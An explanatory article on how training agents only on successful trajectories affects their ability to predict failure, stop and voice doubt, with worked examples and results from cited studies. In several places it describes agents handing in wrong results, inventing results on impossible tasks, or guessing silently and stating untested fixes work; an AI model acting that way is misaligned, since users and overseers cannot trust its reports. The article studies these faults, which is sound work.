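# How training only on successful trajectories affects an agent's sense of when it will fail

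## What does it mean to train an agent only on its successes?

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by taking actions, such as running a command, clicking a button or querying a database, and using each result to choose the next action. Developers often train agents by having a model attempt many tasks, checking which attempts worked, and training the model to imitate only those. This method is simple and raises success rates, but it excludes failed attempts from the training examples. An agent trained this way might expect to succeed at everything. It might keep following a plan that cannot work, or hand in a wrong result when it should have asked for help.

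The claim that today's agents overestimate their chances of success is easily confused with the claim that filtering for success is the reason. The first could be true without the second, because a model may already be overconfident before this kind of training starts, or may become overconfident at some other stage.

### Trajectories, policies and fine-tuning

A *trajectory* is the full record of one attempt at a task. *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues, 2026) represents it as a system message and a task description, followed by a series of pairs, each containing an agent's action and the observation the environment returned. The agent's written reasoning usually counts as part of its actions.

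A *policy* gives the probability of each next action in a given situation. For a language-model agent, the policy is the model itself. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) describes text generation in these terms. The situation is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or a fragment of one), and a finished text counts as a success if it meets some criterion, such as giving a correct answer.

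*Supervised fine-tuning* trains an existing model further on example text. For each token in the example, the procedure computes a loss of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave that token, and then adjusts the model's weights to reduce the total loss. A token given a probability of 90% adds about 0.11 to the loss, and one given 10% adds about 2.30, so the changes to the weights come mostly from tokens the model rated unlikely.

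The loss is computed only on the agent's own tokens in a trajectory. *Exploring Expert Failures Improves LLM Agent Tuning* (Lan, Bai and colleagues, 2025) multiplies each token's loss by a mask that equals 1 inside an action and 0 everywhere else. *ActICL* (2026), a training method for agents that assemble their own context before answering, likewise excludes prompts, images, tool outputs and replayed history from the loss. The model reads all of that material but is not trained to write it. An error message still affects training, because the model learns to produce the next action with that message in its context.

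### Eight attempts at one bug

Suppose a model must fix a bug in a program, and a set of tests checks whether the fix works. The model attempts the task eight times. Its tokens are sampled at random from its policy, so the eight trajectories differ. In one, the model edits the wrong file. In another, it finds the bug immediately, and in a third, it runs out of steps. Three of the eight attempts pass the tests. In *rejection-sampling fine-tuning*, the developer keeps those three trajectories and discards the other five. The developer does the same for thousands of other tasks, pools the trajectories that were kept into one training set, and fine-tunes the model on the reasoning and actions in them.

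The five failures contribute nothing to the loss, so the model gets no signal that the edits in them were wrong and is never trained on a record that runs from those edits to a failed test. Training affects the failed edits only indirectly. The probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to one, so raising the probability of a token from a passing trajectory lowers the others. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) shows through a gradient analysis that every alternative is pushed down in proportion to the probability it already had, whether it belongs to a broken fix or a different correct one.

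If all eight attempts at a task fail, the task drops out of the training set. Hard tasks that remain contribute few examples. Chaudhry (2026), in *Is it RL or Data?*, sampled 192 answers to each of 100 counting problems, about a third of which were hard for the model. Of the 7,961 correct answers that remained after filtering, 595 came from the hard problems. Slinko and colleagues note that the filter removes about 61% of the runs in SWE-smith, a large collection of software-engineering trajectories.

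A successful trajectory can still include mistakes along the way, and developers who train only on successes treat those mistakes differently. *Zephyrus-R1* (2026), which trains weather-reporting agents, keeps a trajectory eligible if the model repaired an error in its own code, although it prefers trajectories with fewer errors. *CUA-Master* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains a computer-use agent, a model that operates ordinary software through the screen and the command line, and its filter is designed to remove mistakes. When an attempt goes wrong, the system restores the environment to a snapshot from before the mistake, lets the agent try again with a hint, and keeps only the branch that worked.

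The meaning of "success" also varies. *EvoCUA* (Xue, Peng and colleagues, 2026) includes tasks that cannot be done. For these, the kept example is the agent's reasoning followed by an action that ends the attempt and declares failure. Training on such examples teaches an agent to give up in some situations, so what success-only training removes depends on what the checker accepts.

### Repeating the rounds, and borrowing someone else's successes

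*Expert iteration* repeats rejection-sampling fine-tuning in rounds. After the first round, the improved model attempts the bug again, and perhaps five of its eight fixes now pass. The next round trains on those five. The name comes from *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (2017), a paper on the board game Hex. In that paper, the expert was a tree search, a program that looks ahead through possible moves. A neural network learned to imitate the search, and the improved network then guided a stronger search. In language-model training, the filter plays the expert's role, since the model's passing attempts are better on average than its attempts as a whole.

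A current example is *Never Stop Thinking* (2026), on agents that reason while a conversation is still going on. Each round samples four trajectories per training scenario from the current model, keeps those that pass every automatic check, and continues training that model on them, without a teacher. Yu and colleagues instead restart each round from the same base model and train it on everything collected so far, about 115,000 tasks by the third round.

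*Filtered imitation* applies the same filter to attempts by a person or a stronger model. In *Marathoner*, Zhang, Ou and colleagues (2026) had the model Kimi K3 work on large programming tasks, kept the runs that passed all the unit tests, and trained a different model on them. Even if the developers had kept every run, the training data would hold no information about which tasks the student itself would fail, because the discarded failures were the teacher's.

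Many pipelines combine these methods. Lan and colleagues describe one that starts with successful trajectories from GPT-4 and then adds the smaller model's own successes round by round. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, GPT-4 succeeded on only about 35% of the training tasks, so the smaller model started with no demonstrations for the other 65%. Roughly half of those tasks were still unsolved after later rounds.

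Researchers use overlapping terms for this kind of training. *FailForge* (2026) treats rejection-sampling fine-tuning and "filtered behavior cloning" as the same thing. Russo groups all these methods under *success conditioning*, the ideal of acting as the old policy did in its successful attempts.

### What reinforcement learning does with the five failures

Reinforcement learning also starts from attempts and a checker, but it uses the failed attempts too. In GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a widely used version, each attempt receives a reward, here 1 for passing and 0 for failing. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the group's standard deviation to get a weight for each attempt. For the bug with three passes in eight, the average is 0.375 and the standard deviation about 0.48, so each success gets a weight of about +1.29 and each failure about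 −0.77. A positive weight makes the tokens of that attempt more probable, and a negative weight makes them less probable. The weights in a group always sum to zero, so the five failures together have as large a total weight as the three successes, with the opposite sign. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning, by comparison, gives each success a weight of 1 and each failure a weight of 0. When all eight attempts fail or all eight pass, GRPO gives every attempt a weight of zero, and the model learns nothing from the task.

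It is unclear how much training on failures improves accuracy. *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao and colleagues, 2025) found that training only on correct answers came close to GRPO on reasoning problems. Chaudhry gave both methods the same problems and the same checker, and GRPO scored 8 to 11 percentage points higher. Three rounds of expert iteration closed about 30% of the gap on the set where he tried them. He tested only one small model on one artificial counting task.

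Zhu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train models on mathematics, either only by rewarding correct answers or only by penalising wrong ones. On one of their two models, rewarding correct answers improved the first attempt, but with more than eight attempts per problem the trained model solved fewer problems than the untrained one. Penalising wrong answers improved results at nearly every number of attempts. They describe the model trained only on rewards as overconfident, meaning that its probability is concentrated on a few answers. The word can also mean that an agent overestimates its chance of completing a task, which is a different fault.

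Penalizing failures makes an agent less likely to make a bad edit, but an ordinary pass-or-fail reward is the same whether the agent was certain or doubtful beforehand. So neither penalizing failures nor training only on successes directly trains an agent to state its chance of success.

### How common the practice is

Slinko and colleagues call rejection-sampling fine-tuning a standard method for training language-model agents. *FailForge* reports that most training pipelines for coding agents keep verified trajectories and discard failed ones. Rejection sampling predates these agents, and the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes it as one of the most widely used and least documented techniques for fitting chat models to human preferences.

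Recent computer-use agents follow this pattern closely. *UI-Mate* (2026) keeps only trajectories in which a step-by-step check confirms every required outcome. *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026) takes its general examples from tasks that a judge marked as completed and its long examples from runs that a checking script accepted. In *Fara-1.5*, Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues (2026) trained a family of web-browsing agents on trajectories from a GPT-5.4-based system, keeping only those that passed three separate verifiers. One verifier rejects attempts in which the agent should have turned to the user but did not.

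*Fara-1.5* relies on supervised fine-tuning. Most of the others (*UI-Mate*, *CUA-Master*, *Marathoner* and *NorthCUA*) add reinforcement learning afterwards, and *EvoCUA* follows its filtered stage with training on pairs of better and worse actions from failed runs. Xue and colleagues explain that the filtered stage "does not explicitly correct what it does wrong". Agents trained only on successes are therefore no longer typical, and an overconfident agent in use today has usually had several kinds of training that might be responsible.

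### Predicting, stopping and recovering

An agent's "sense of when it will fail" covers three abilities. The first is prediction, which means accurately estimating, before or during a task, how likely the attempt is to succeed. The second is stopping, which includes declining an impossible task, dropping a bad plan and asking a person for help. The third is recovery, which means noticing its own error and getting back to a path that can succeed.

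An agent can recognise that a task is impossible and still respond wrongly. In *Agentic Self-Awareness*, Chen, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) altered computer-terminal tasks so that nobody could complete them as given, for instance by asking for eleven records when only five had ever existed. Their agent identified the obstacle in 54 of 64 tasks (84.4%) but responded fully correctly in only 26 (40.6%). To be fully correct, the agent itself had to abandon the task, for the right reason and without inventing a result. This standard is stricter on several counts, so the gap does not only reflect failures to act on what the agent knew. The tasks also test something narrower than prediction in general. An agent that spots impossible requests may be poor at judging its own skill, since a task can be feasible but beyond that particular agent.

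The ability to recover from errors is also separate from calibration. A well-calibrated agent may know that its last edit broke the program but not how to repair it, while an agent that fixes most of its errors may still report 99% confidence every time.

### Measuring a forecast

Prediction is the easiest of the three to score because each forecast is a number and each task has an outcome. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) uses three measures.

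An agent is *calibrated* if its stated probabilities match how often it succeeds. For example, it should succeed at about 70% of the tasks to which it gives a 70% chance of success. The usual way to measure calibration is to sort forecasts into bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and actual success rate in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each by the number of forecasts in its bin.

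The *Brier score* is the average of (*c* − *y*)², where *c* is the stated confidence and *y* is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Lower scores are better, and answering 50% every time gives 0.25. If the true chance of success is *p*, the expected score is (*c* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*), which is smallest when *c* equals *p*. An agent therefore gets its best expected score by stating its honest estimate. Rabanser and colleagues report one minus this score, so higher is better in their results.

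*AUROC* measures *discrimination*. It is the fraction of all pairs of one success and one failure in which the success received the higher confidence. Guessing would give 0.5, and ranking every success above every failure would give 1.

Here are three invented agents forecasting the same five tasks, of which three succeed.

| Task | Outcome | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | success | 70% | 90% | 99% |
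| 2 | success | 60% | 80% | 98% |
| 3 | success | 50% | 70% | 97% |
| 4 | failure | 65% | 40% | 95% |
| 5 | failure | 55% | 20% | 94% |
| **Average confidence** | 60% succeed | 60% | 60% | 97% |
| **Brier score** | | 0.245 | 0.068 | 0.358 |
| **AUROC** | | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

Agent A is well calibrated on average, since its mean confidence equals its success rate. But it gives the success higher confidence than the failure in only three of the six success–failure pairs, so a user couldn't rely on a confidence cut-off to decide which results to check. Its Brier score would improve slightly, to 0.24, if it answered 60% every time. Agent B has the same mean confidence and separates its successes cleanly from its failures. Agent C is badly overconfident and has the worst Brier score, but it ranks every success above every failure, so a user who knew its record could catch both failures by reviewing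 everything below 96%.

Real agents also show this split between calibration and discrimination. Rabanser and colleagues asked 15 models to rate their confidence after finishing each task. Calibration had improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination had generally improved on τ-bench, a customer-service simulation, but not on GAIA, a set of research and file-handling tasks, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. Better calibration alone is weak evidence that an agent can predict a particular failure, because an agent could improve its calibration by learning its average success rate and reporting that number for every task.

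## What does keeping only successes remove from the training data?

When a developer discards failed attempts, each action's share of the training data rises or falls according to how often that action leads to success. Suppose a coding agent reaches the same point in a task 1,000 times. In 400 attempts it reads the tests first, and half of those succeed. In the other 600 it edits the code straight away, and a quarter of those succeed. The filter keeps 200 attempts in which the agent read the tests first and 150 in which it did not. The share of attempts that read the tests first rises from 40% to 57%, so a model that copies the kept attempts perfectly will read the tests first 57% of the time.

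The general rule is:

*new probability of an action = old probability × (success rate after that action ÷ average success rate in that situation)*

In the example, that is 0.40 × (0.50 ÷ 0.35) = 0.57. Russo derives the rule from Bayes' theorem and writes it as π₊(a | s) = π₀(a | s) × Q(s, a) / V(s), where π₀ is the old policy and π₊ is the new one. Q(s, a) is the chance of eventual success after taking action a in situation s, and V(s) is the chance of success from s before the agent chooses an action. A situation includes the task and everything that has happened so far. Both chances assume that the old policy chooses every remaining step, so an action can have a low success rate because this agent usually mishandles what comes next.

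### Quitting

Stopping early is also an action. In *SWE-smith* (2025), a project that trains coding agents, the agent uses the same "submit" command when it has finished and when it cannot go on. If the checker counts stopping early as failure, the success rate after it is zero, so the formula multiplies its probability by zero. One exact round then removes early stopping entirely, even if the agent often stopped early before and had good reasons to.

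Suppose an agent quits half of its tasks and succeeds at 20% of those it attempts, so its overall success rate is 10%. After one exact round it attempts everything, which doubles its success rate to 20% but also doubles its failure rate from 40% to 80%. If a success is worth 1, stopping 0 and a failure −1, the agent's average payoff falls from −0.3 to −0.6. With those payoffs an attempt is worthwhile only if its chance of success is above 50%, so this agent would have done best to quit every time.

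Pan, Wang and colleagues (2024) recorded a similar change in a real agent in *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model for two rounds on its own successful bug fixes and counted how often it submitted an empty patch, which changes no code. The table compares their results with the invented agent's, using the same invented payoffs for both.

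| | No attempt or empty patch | Success | Failure | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented agent, before | 50% | 10% | 40% | −0.30 |
| Invented agent, after one exact round | 0% | 20% | 80% | −0.60 |
| 7B coding model, before | 56.3% | 7.0% | 36.7% | −0.30 |
| 7B coding model, after two rounds | 23.3% | 10.0% | 66.7% | −0.57 |

The 32-billion-parameter model's share of empty patches fell from 24.3% to 9.7%, while its success rate rose only from 19.0% to 19.7%. Nearly all of the net increase in non-empty patches therefore came from wrong ones. Empty patches are only a rough measure of quitting, though, because an agent can also produce one by getting stuck.

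The formula treats good and bad reasons for quitting alike. If an agent succeeds at only 1% of its attempts in some situation and wisely quits 99% of the time, the filter keeps only the rare successes, and the ideal policy under the formula is to attempt every time. If the agent never succeeds from a situation, the formula divides zero by zero. Russo excludes such cases by assuming that success is always possible. In practice, an impossible task adds nothing to the training data, so the trained agent's behaviour on such a task depends on habits from other tasks or from earlier training. Pipelines that count a correct declaration of failure as a success, such as that of Xue and colleagues, are an exception.

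Reinforcement learning that rewards only success also discourages quitting, because quitting earns no more than a wrong answer. Russo shows that the first step of training on successes points in the same direction as a step of REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement-learning algorithm, when a success earns 1 and everything else earns 0.

### Hard tasks

A similar formula shows how much the filter reduces the share of hard tasks. A situation's share of the kept data equals its share before filtering, multiplied by the success rate from that situation and divided by the overall success rate. Suppose half of the attempts are at easy tasks, which the agent completes 90% of the time, and half are at hard tasks, which it completes 10% of the time. The overall success rate is 50%, so hard tasks fall from half of the data to a tenth.

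Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *DART-Math*, measured this effect in MetaMathQA, a collection of model-written solutions to mathematics problems. Although the hardest of five difficulty levels had the most original problems, it supplied only 10.5% of the solutions in the part of the collection they examined. Sampling and filtering produced no new solution for 51.1% of the problems at that level.

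Current agent pipelines also lose many tasks. Zhang and colleagues ran their teacher model on 53,000 programming tasks, using three different programs to connect the model to its tools, and kept 40,820 successful trajectories. At least 12,180 tasks are therefore missing from the training data, and more if some trajectories solved the same task. Some of this loss may be useful, because the tasks were generated automatically and some of the missing ones may have been faulty, whereas a success shows that a task is solvable.

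A common remedy is to keep a fixed number of successes per task. Tong and colleagues kept sampling until each problem had 40 correct solutions or reached a limit on attempts. At the success rates in the example above, 40 solutions would take about 44 attempts at an easy task and 400 at a hard one. Models trained on their data did better on average across six mathematics benchmarks than models trained with the ordinary filter. Pan and colleagues kept at most two successes per task, which worked slightly better than keeping all of them. *Dual-Phase LLM Reasoning* (2026) increases the number of attempts steeply with difficulty, for example from 2 to 10 to 100.

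Rebalancing gives the model more practice on hard problems but doesn't indicate that they are hard. If the developer keeps 40 correct solutions to each problem, one that took 44 attempts and one that took 400 contribute equally to the training set, because the developer discarded the failed attempts that showed the difference.

### Voiced doubt

Models' written reasoning often includes expressions of doubt, such as a remark that a step may be wrong. If these are more common in failed attempts, keeping only successes makes them rarer in the training data. Suppose half of an agent's attempts succeed, and doubt appears in 60% of its failures and 20% of its successes. Doubt then appears in 40% of all attempts but only 20% of the kept ones.

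Real models do hedge more when they are wrong, although the difference is smaller. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found hedges in 24.7% of wrong answers and 11.1% of right ones. Its error rates imply that about 17% of all answers contained hedges, so keeping only the right answers would reduce that share to 11%. *Teach Yourself Where to Look* (2026) counted words such as "wait" and "maybe" in reasoning traces and also found more of them in incorrect responses.

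Keeping only successes can make doubt rarer in the data without making it rarer on any given task. If all the tasks in the example are equally hard, attempts with doubt succeed 25% of the time and attempts without it 67% of the time. A model that copies the kept attempts will then voice doubt half as often as before. But the same totals could come from an even mix of easy and hard tasks. Suppose the agent completes 75% of the easy tasks and never voices doubt on them. It completes 25% of the hard tasks and voices doubt in 80% of its attempts at them, with the same success rate whether it doubts or not. Doubt again appears in 60% of failures and 20% of successes. In this case the formula does not reduce doubt on either kind of task, because attempts at the same task are equally likely to succeed with or without it. The ideal policy still voices doubt in 80% of its attempts at hard tasks, and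 doubt is rarer in the kept data only because fewer of the kept attempts are at hard tasks.

A real model does not learn a separate policy for each task, so it might learn the lower overall rate as a general habit. A small amount of training data can change such habits. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) found in *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* that 800 training examples were enough to instil or suppress expressions of doubt in mathematical reasoning.

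They also found that doubt can be useful. They cut off failed solutions partway through, inserted a phrase such as "Wait, is that correct?" and let the model continue. About 15% of the failed solutions then reached the right answer. Almost none did when they cut a solution off near its end and inserted nothing. At points like these, the exact formula would make doubt more common, because doubt raises the chance of success. A model trained on filtered data may learn to doubt less overall without learning where doubt helps.

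### Repeated rounds

Expert iteration applies the formula in every round, so differences compound. Suppose an agent starts by choosing equally often between two options, one that succeeds 30% of the time and one that succeeds 60% of the time. Each round doubles the odds in favour of the better option, from 1:1 to 2:1, then 4:1, then 8:1. After three rounds, the agent chooses the weaker option only 11% of the time, and its success rate has risen from 45% to about 57%.

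The same arithmetic applies to doubt. In the version of the example where all tasks are equally hard, the share of attempts with doubt falls from 40% to 20%, then 9%, then 3%, provided the success rates with and without doubt don't change.

Training only on successes rescales the probability of each action, so an action that the policy never takes stays at zero probability. Russo notes that success conditioning does not force an agent to explore, and that progress could stall if the policy collapses onto poor choices.

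### A guarantee about the success rate

Despite these losses, exact success conditioning never lowers an agent's success rate in any situation from which the old policy can succeed, as Russo proves. For a single choice, the new policy takes each action with its old probability multiplied by Q/V, so its average success rate is the average of Q² under the old policy, divided by V. The average of a set of squares is never smaller than the square of the average, which here is V². The new success rate is therefore at least V²/V, or V. The same argument applies to each later choice.

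The gain depends on what Russo calls *action-influence*, which is the squared ratio of the success rates' standard deviation across actions to their mean. The relative increase in the success rate is at least this large, and exactly this large for a single choice. In the quitting example, the two success rates are 0 and 0.2. Their mean and standard deviation are both 0.1, so the action-influence is 1 and the success rate rises by 100%.

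When the available actions are about equally likely to succeed, training only on successes barely improves the agent. Russo gives the example of an agent that chooses equally between two options that succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time. One round of training raises its success rate from 50% to 50.005%, although always choosing the better option would give 50.5%.

Action-influence also equals the change in the policy as measured by the χ² divergence, which is the squared relative change in each action's probability, averaged over the old policy. Russo proves that, to a first approximation, success conditioning gives the largest possible improvement for the amount it changes the policy, and calls it a conservative method.

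Keeping only successes strictly limits how much more common rare actions can become, because the χ² measure penalises such increases heavily, but it limits the removal of actions much less. For example, quitting can fall from 50% to zero with a χ² value of only 1. TRPO (Trust Region Policy Optimization), a reinforcement-learning method, limits change with a different measure, which becomes infinite if an action is removed completely.

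The theorem is compatible with the worry about agents that fail to stop, because it covers only how often an agent succeeds. Stopping and handing in a wrong result both count as zero. In the quitting example, the agent's success rate rises exactly as much as the theorem predicts, but its average loss doubles.

Russo also shows how to extend the guarantee to payoffs. The method rescales payoffs to run from 0 to 1, so that a success is worth 1, stopping 0.5 and a failure 0, and keeps each trajectory with a probability equal to its rescaled payoff. In the quitting example, the filter keeps every success, a random half of the early stops and none of the failures. It therefore keeps 50% of quitting trajectories, 20% of attempts and 35% of trajectories overall, which raises the probability of quitting from 50% to 71%. The average payoff improves from −0.30 to −0.17. The success rate falls from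 10% to about 6%, a reasonable tradeoff when failures are penalized this heavily. The training data still contain no failed attempts, so an agent can learn to stop more often without seeing any, provided stopping earns credit in the filter.

### Luck

Russo warns that successful trajectories include "lucky draws" from the environment that may have helped them succeed, and an imitator cannot recreate this luck by copying the actions.

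*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) illustrates the problem with a gambling game. One action always pays 1, and two others are gambles that lose on average. The policy that generated the data chooses each action a third of the time. Among the plays that paid exactly 1, two-thirds used the safe action and one-third used one of the gambles and won. A model that imitates those plays therefore gambles a third of the time. That gamble loses 2.5 on average, so the model's average return is ⅔ × 1 − ⅓ × 2.5 = −0.17, although every play it imitated earned 1. More data would not help, because the filter removes every play in which the same gamble lost.

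Paster and colleagues prove that imitating successful attempts at a goal achieves it reliably only if the goal does not depend on luck in the environment. They tested this on a simplified version of 2048, a puzzle game with random tiles. A model conditioned on winning won about 57% of its games. Their own method, which groups trajectories so that luck does not determine the grouping and then scores each group by its average result, won about 81%.

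Russo attributes such failures to a mismatch between the filter and the real objective. In the gambling game, a filter that checks only whether a play paid 1 ignores how much the gamble loses at other times. This kind of luck affects agents that use tools but not models that only write text, for which each new situation is the earlier text plus the chosen token. If a task depends on a download that works half the time, the download will have worked in every trajectory the developer keeps. The agent might also come to treat its own actions as evidence of success, but that is a separate problem.

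### Several goals at once

*Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal* (Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues, 2022) shows that imitating successes can make an agent worse, and that repeating the process can make it worse still. This seems to contradict Russo's guarantee. The agents in the paper pursue several goals and learn by labelling each attempt with whatever goal it happened to reach.

An invented example shows how this can do harm. Turning left leads to goal A 60% of the time and goal B 40% of the time, and turning right does the reverse. An agent that turns the correct way 90% of the time reaches its goal in 58% of attempts. Suppose we pool equal numbers of its attempts at both goals and label each attempt with the goal it reached. Half of the pooled attempts turned left, and 60% of those that reached A had turned left. An agent trained on them turns left only 60% of the time when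 its goal is A, and its success rate falls to 52%. In Eysenbach and colleagues' example, the loss is about 13%.

The harm comes from pooling actions that the agent took in pursuit of different goals. They agree that exact updates improve the policy when there is only one goal, since there is then nothing to pool. Ordinary rejection-sampling fine-tuning avoids the problem because the task is part of the situation and the checker evaluates each attempt only on that task. The problem could return if a developer relabelled failed attempts as successes at other tasks.

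### From the ideal to real fine-tuning

The formula assumes that the model copies the kept trajectories perfectly, but real fine-tuning falls well short of that. An empty patch can never fix a bug, so by the formula, the 7-billion-parameter model that Pan and colleagues trained should have stopped producing empty patches after one round. It still submitted them on 29.0% of tasks. Fine-tuning starts from a model that already has behaviors from pretraining, and these can persist even when the new examples don't contain them.

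In a separate experiment, Pan and colleagues trained models of three sizes on 491 successful trajectories from stronger models. On one benchmark, the agent repeated the same action three times in a row in 17% to 47% of runs before training, depending on the model's size, and still did so in 18% to 31% afterwards. Useful habits, such as stopping or voicing doubt, may also persist after training on only successes, so the worked examples probably overstate how much a single round of real training removes.

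The guarantee against getting worse does not carry over either. When Pan and colleagues added 868 of their 32-billion-parameter model's own successes to the 491 from stronger models, the model's success rate on that benchmark fell from 15.3% to 8.7%.

Russo shows that when copying is imperfect, the trained model's success rate can differ from the ideal by at most √(MΔ/2). Here Δ is the model's excess loss over a whole trajectory, and M is 1 when the environment involves no luck and can be larger when it does. With M = 1, an excess loss of 0.02 allows a difference of 10 percentage points. The successful trajectories from the stronger models averaged about 19,000 tokens, so very small errors on each token can add up to an excess loss far above 0.02.

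The formula also treats each situation separately, whereas a trained model has to apply what it learned to new tasks. Suppose an agent always picks one of two plausible fixes without testing either, and half of its guesses are right. A model that perfectly copies the kept attempts will reproduce the correct guesses on the training tasks. On a new task, it has no correct guess to copy, but it keeps the habit of guessing without testing. The training data contain no examples of that habit leading to failure.

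## Can an imitator take its own actions as evidence that it will succeed?

A model trained only on an agent's correct guesses could pick up the habit of guessing. It could also learn to treat choosing an answer as evidence that the answer is correct, because every guess in its training data was right. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) call this error a *self-delusion* in *Shaking the foundations* and explain it with a game involving two boxes.

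### The prize and the frog

One box holds a prize and the other a frog, and both arrangements are equally likely. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A model learns from records of these games, which show the box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew beforehand.

In the records, the expert opens each box half the time and always finds the prize. Anyone watching the expert open box 1 can therefore be certain that the prize is there. But suppose the model now plays the game itself. It copies the overall frequencies in the records, so it picks a box at random. If it then treats its own choice of box 1 as it would treat the expert's, Bayes' theorem gives:

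*P(prize in box 1 | box 1 chosen) = (½ × 1) ÷ (½ × 1 + ½ × 0) = 1*

The 1 and the 0 are the expert's chances of choosing box 1 when the prize is in box 1 and when it is in box 2. They are wrong for the model, which chooses box 1 half the time wherever the prize is. With the right numbers, the result is:

*(½ × ½) ÷ (½ × ½ + ½ × ½) = ½*

The first calculation *conditions* on the action, so the action is evidence about its causes. The second treats the action as an *intervention*, written do(*a*), which carries no information about what came before it. Similarly, you can learn something about a patient's illness by watching a doctor choose a drug, but not by picking a drug at random yourself.

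In longer games, the agent also sees results. If θ is the hidden fact, *a* the action and *o* the result, the two rules are:

- conditioning: P(θ | *a*, *o*) ∝ P(θ) × P(*a* | θ) × P(*o* | θ, *a*)
- intervention: P(θ | do(*a*), *o*) ∝ P(θ) × P(*o* | θ, *a*)

The two rules differ only in the term P(*a* | θ), the evidence from the action itself. An agent that uses the second rule learns only from the effects of its actions.

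The model's uncertainty is still visible before it acts, because it gives each box a probability of ½. If it played the same game many times, it would open different boxes and predict a prize every time.

### Confidence that rises after failure

Ortega and colleagues also simulated a slot machine with five arms. The best arm pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert pulls the best arm 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. An imitator that doesn't know which arm is best can become more confident that it has found the best arm each time it pulls that arm and wins nothing. The table shows the results of applying the two rules to repeated losing pulls of one arm.

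| Losing pulls of the same arm | Chance that it is the best arm, by conditioning | Correct chance, by intervention |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 33% | 8% |
| 2 | 50% | 3% |
| 3 | 67% | 1% |

An expert is six times as likely to pull an arm if that arm is the best one, but a pull is only three times as likely to lose if the arm is not the best. When the model mistakes its own pulls for an expert's, each losing pull therefore doubles the odds that this arm is the best rather than any particular other arm.

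In one simulated run with conditioning, the model pulled arm 3 in 19 of 20 rounds, although that arm gave a reward only five times and arm 1 was the best. The model settled on a wrong arm in two of the three runs with conditioning, but ended up mostly pulling the best arm in all three runs with intervention.

### Copying someone who knew more

Hidden knowledge also distorts how often an imitator asks questions. Suppose a developer trains a model on transcripts of an assistant who books trips for an employer. The assistant knows the employer's preferences well and asks about them in only 5% of bookings. A model that imitates the transcripts perfectly will also ask in 5% of bookings, even if it lacks a fact it needs in 60% of them. In at least 55% of bookings, it will guess and act as confidently as if it knew the missing fact.

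The mathematics is the same as for the boxes. If *x* is what the model can see and *h* is what only the assistant knew, the best imitation is:

*P(a | x) = Σ P(h | x) × P(a | x, h)*, summed over every possible *h*

Sampling an action from this mixture is equivalent to making up a value for the missing fact and then acting as the assistant would have if that value were true. Weihs, Jain and colleagues prove that imitation averages out a teacher's hidden knowledge in this way in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (2020).

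The transcripts contain no case in which the assistant lacked a fact it needed and booked anyway, so the model doesn't learn from them to say when it is guessing. The developer can add the employer's preferences to the prompt, but the agent will guess any that are left out without saying so.

The reverse happens when the model knows more than the person it imitates. It asks questions it could answer itself, and may ignore what it knows and make the decision that person would have made. This wastes time and hides the model's ability, but is usually less dangerous. A model can make both errors, in different subjects. Differences in skill have the same effect as differences in information. For example, a model that imitates someone good at mental arithmetic will use a calculator too rarely if its own arithmetic is worse.

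Simple experiments confirm that imitators don't learn to seek information that their experts already had. *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (2024) describes a choice between two doors, one hiding gold and the other a tiger. The agent can listen at the doors before choosing, but the expert knows where the tiger is and never listens. The imitator therefore sees no examples of listening and opens a door at random. In *IGDrivSim* (2024), a benchmark for autonomous driving, an imitator with a limited view never learned to explore when its expert could always see the goal. It learned the best policy quickly when both had the same view.

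Weihs and colleagues tested a harsher version. One door opens with a code and gives a reward of 1. Of the other doors, one gives 2 and the rest give −2, and only the expert knows which one gives 2. The expert never uses the code, so the imitator never learns it and picks among the other doors at random. The best pure imitation method averaged −0.59. A method that imitated the expert only where the learner could reproduce the expert's choices, and used reinforcement learning elsewhere, reached 1.

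Language models show a similar pattern when their training data contain facts that are new to them. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024) kept the amount of training data fixed and varied the share of new facts. The larger that share, the worse the model did on test questions about other facts.

In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) tested whether training on "I don't know" answers helps. When they used that answer for questions the model could not answer, the trained model gave it more often as test questions became less familiar. When they assigned the same number of "I don't know" answers to questions at random, familiarity did not affect how often the model gave that answer. A person's admissions of ignorance may therefore be poor training data for a model with different gaps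 in its knowledge.

### How a filter can imitate an expert

Filtering for success can produce the same data without any expert. Suppose an agent with no information about where the prize is plays the box game 1,000 times, choosing at random, and wins 500 times. It found the prize in box 1 in about 250 of those wins and in box 2 in the rest. These 500 records look exactly like 500 games played by the expert. A model that learns to predict them will predict a prize with certainty whichever box it opens, although the agent that produced them won only half its games.

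Ortega and colleagues make the general point that conditioning on a desired outcome can itself cause a self-delusion. In the problem of lucky draws, the model copies a gamble that happened to pay off. With a self-delusion, it also draws a false conclusion about the world from having made the gamble.

The training loss usually leaves out the environment's responses, so a real agent does not learn directly to predict a prize or a passing test. The error would have to come from the agent's own text, such as a statement that a fix works or a decision to submit it untested. The kept trajectories may contain many such statements, hardly any of which turned out to be false.

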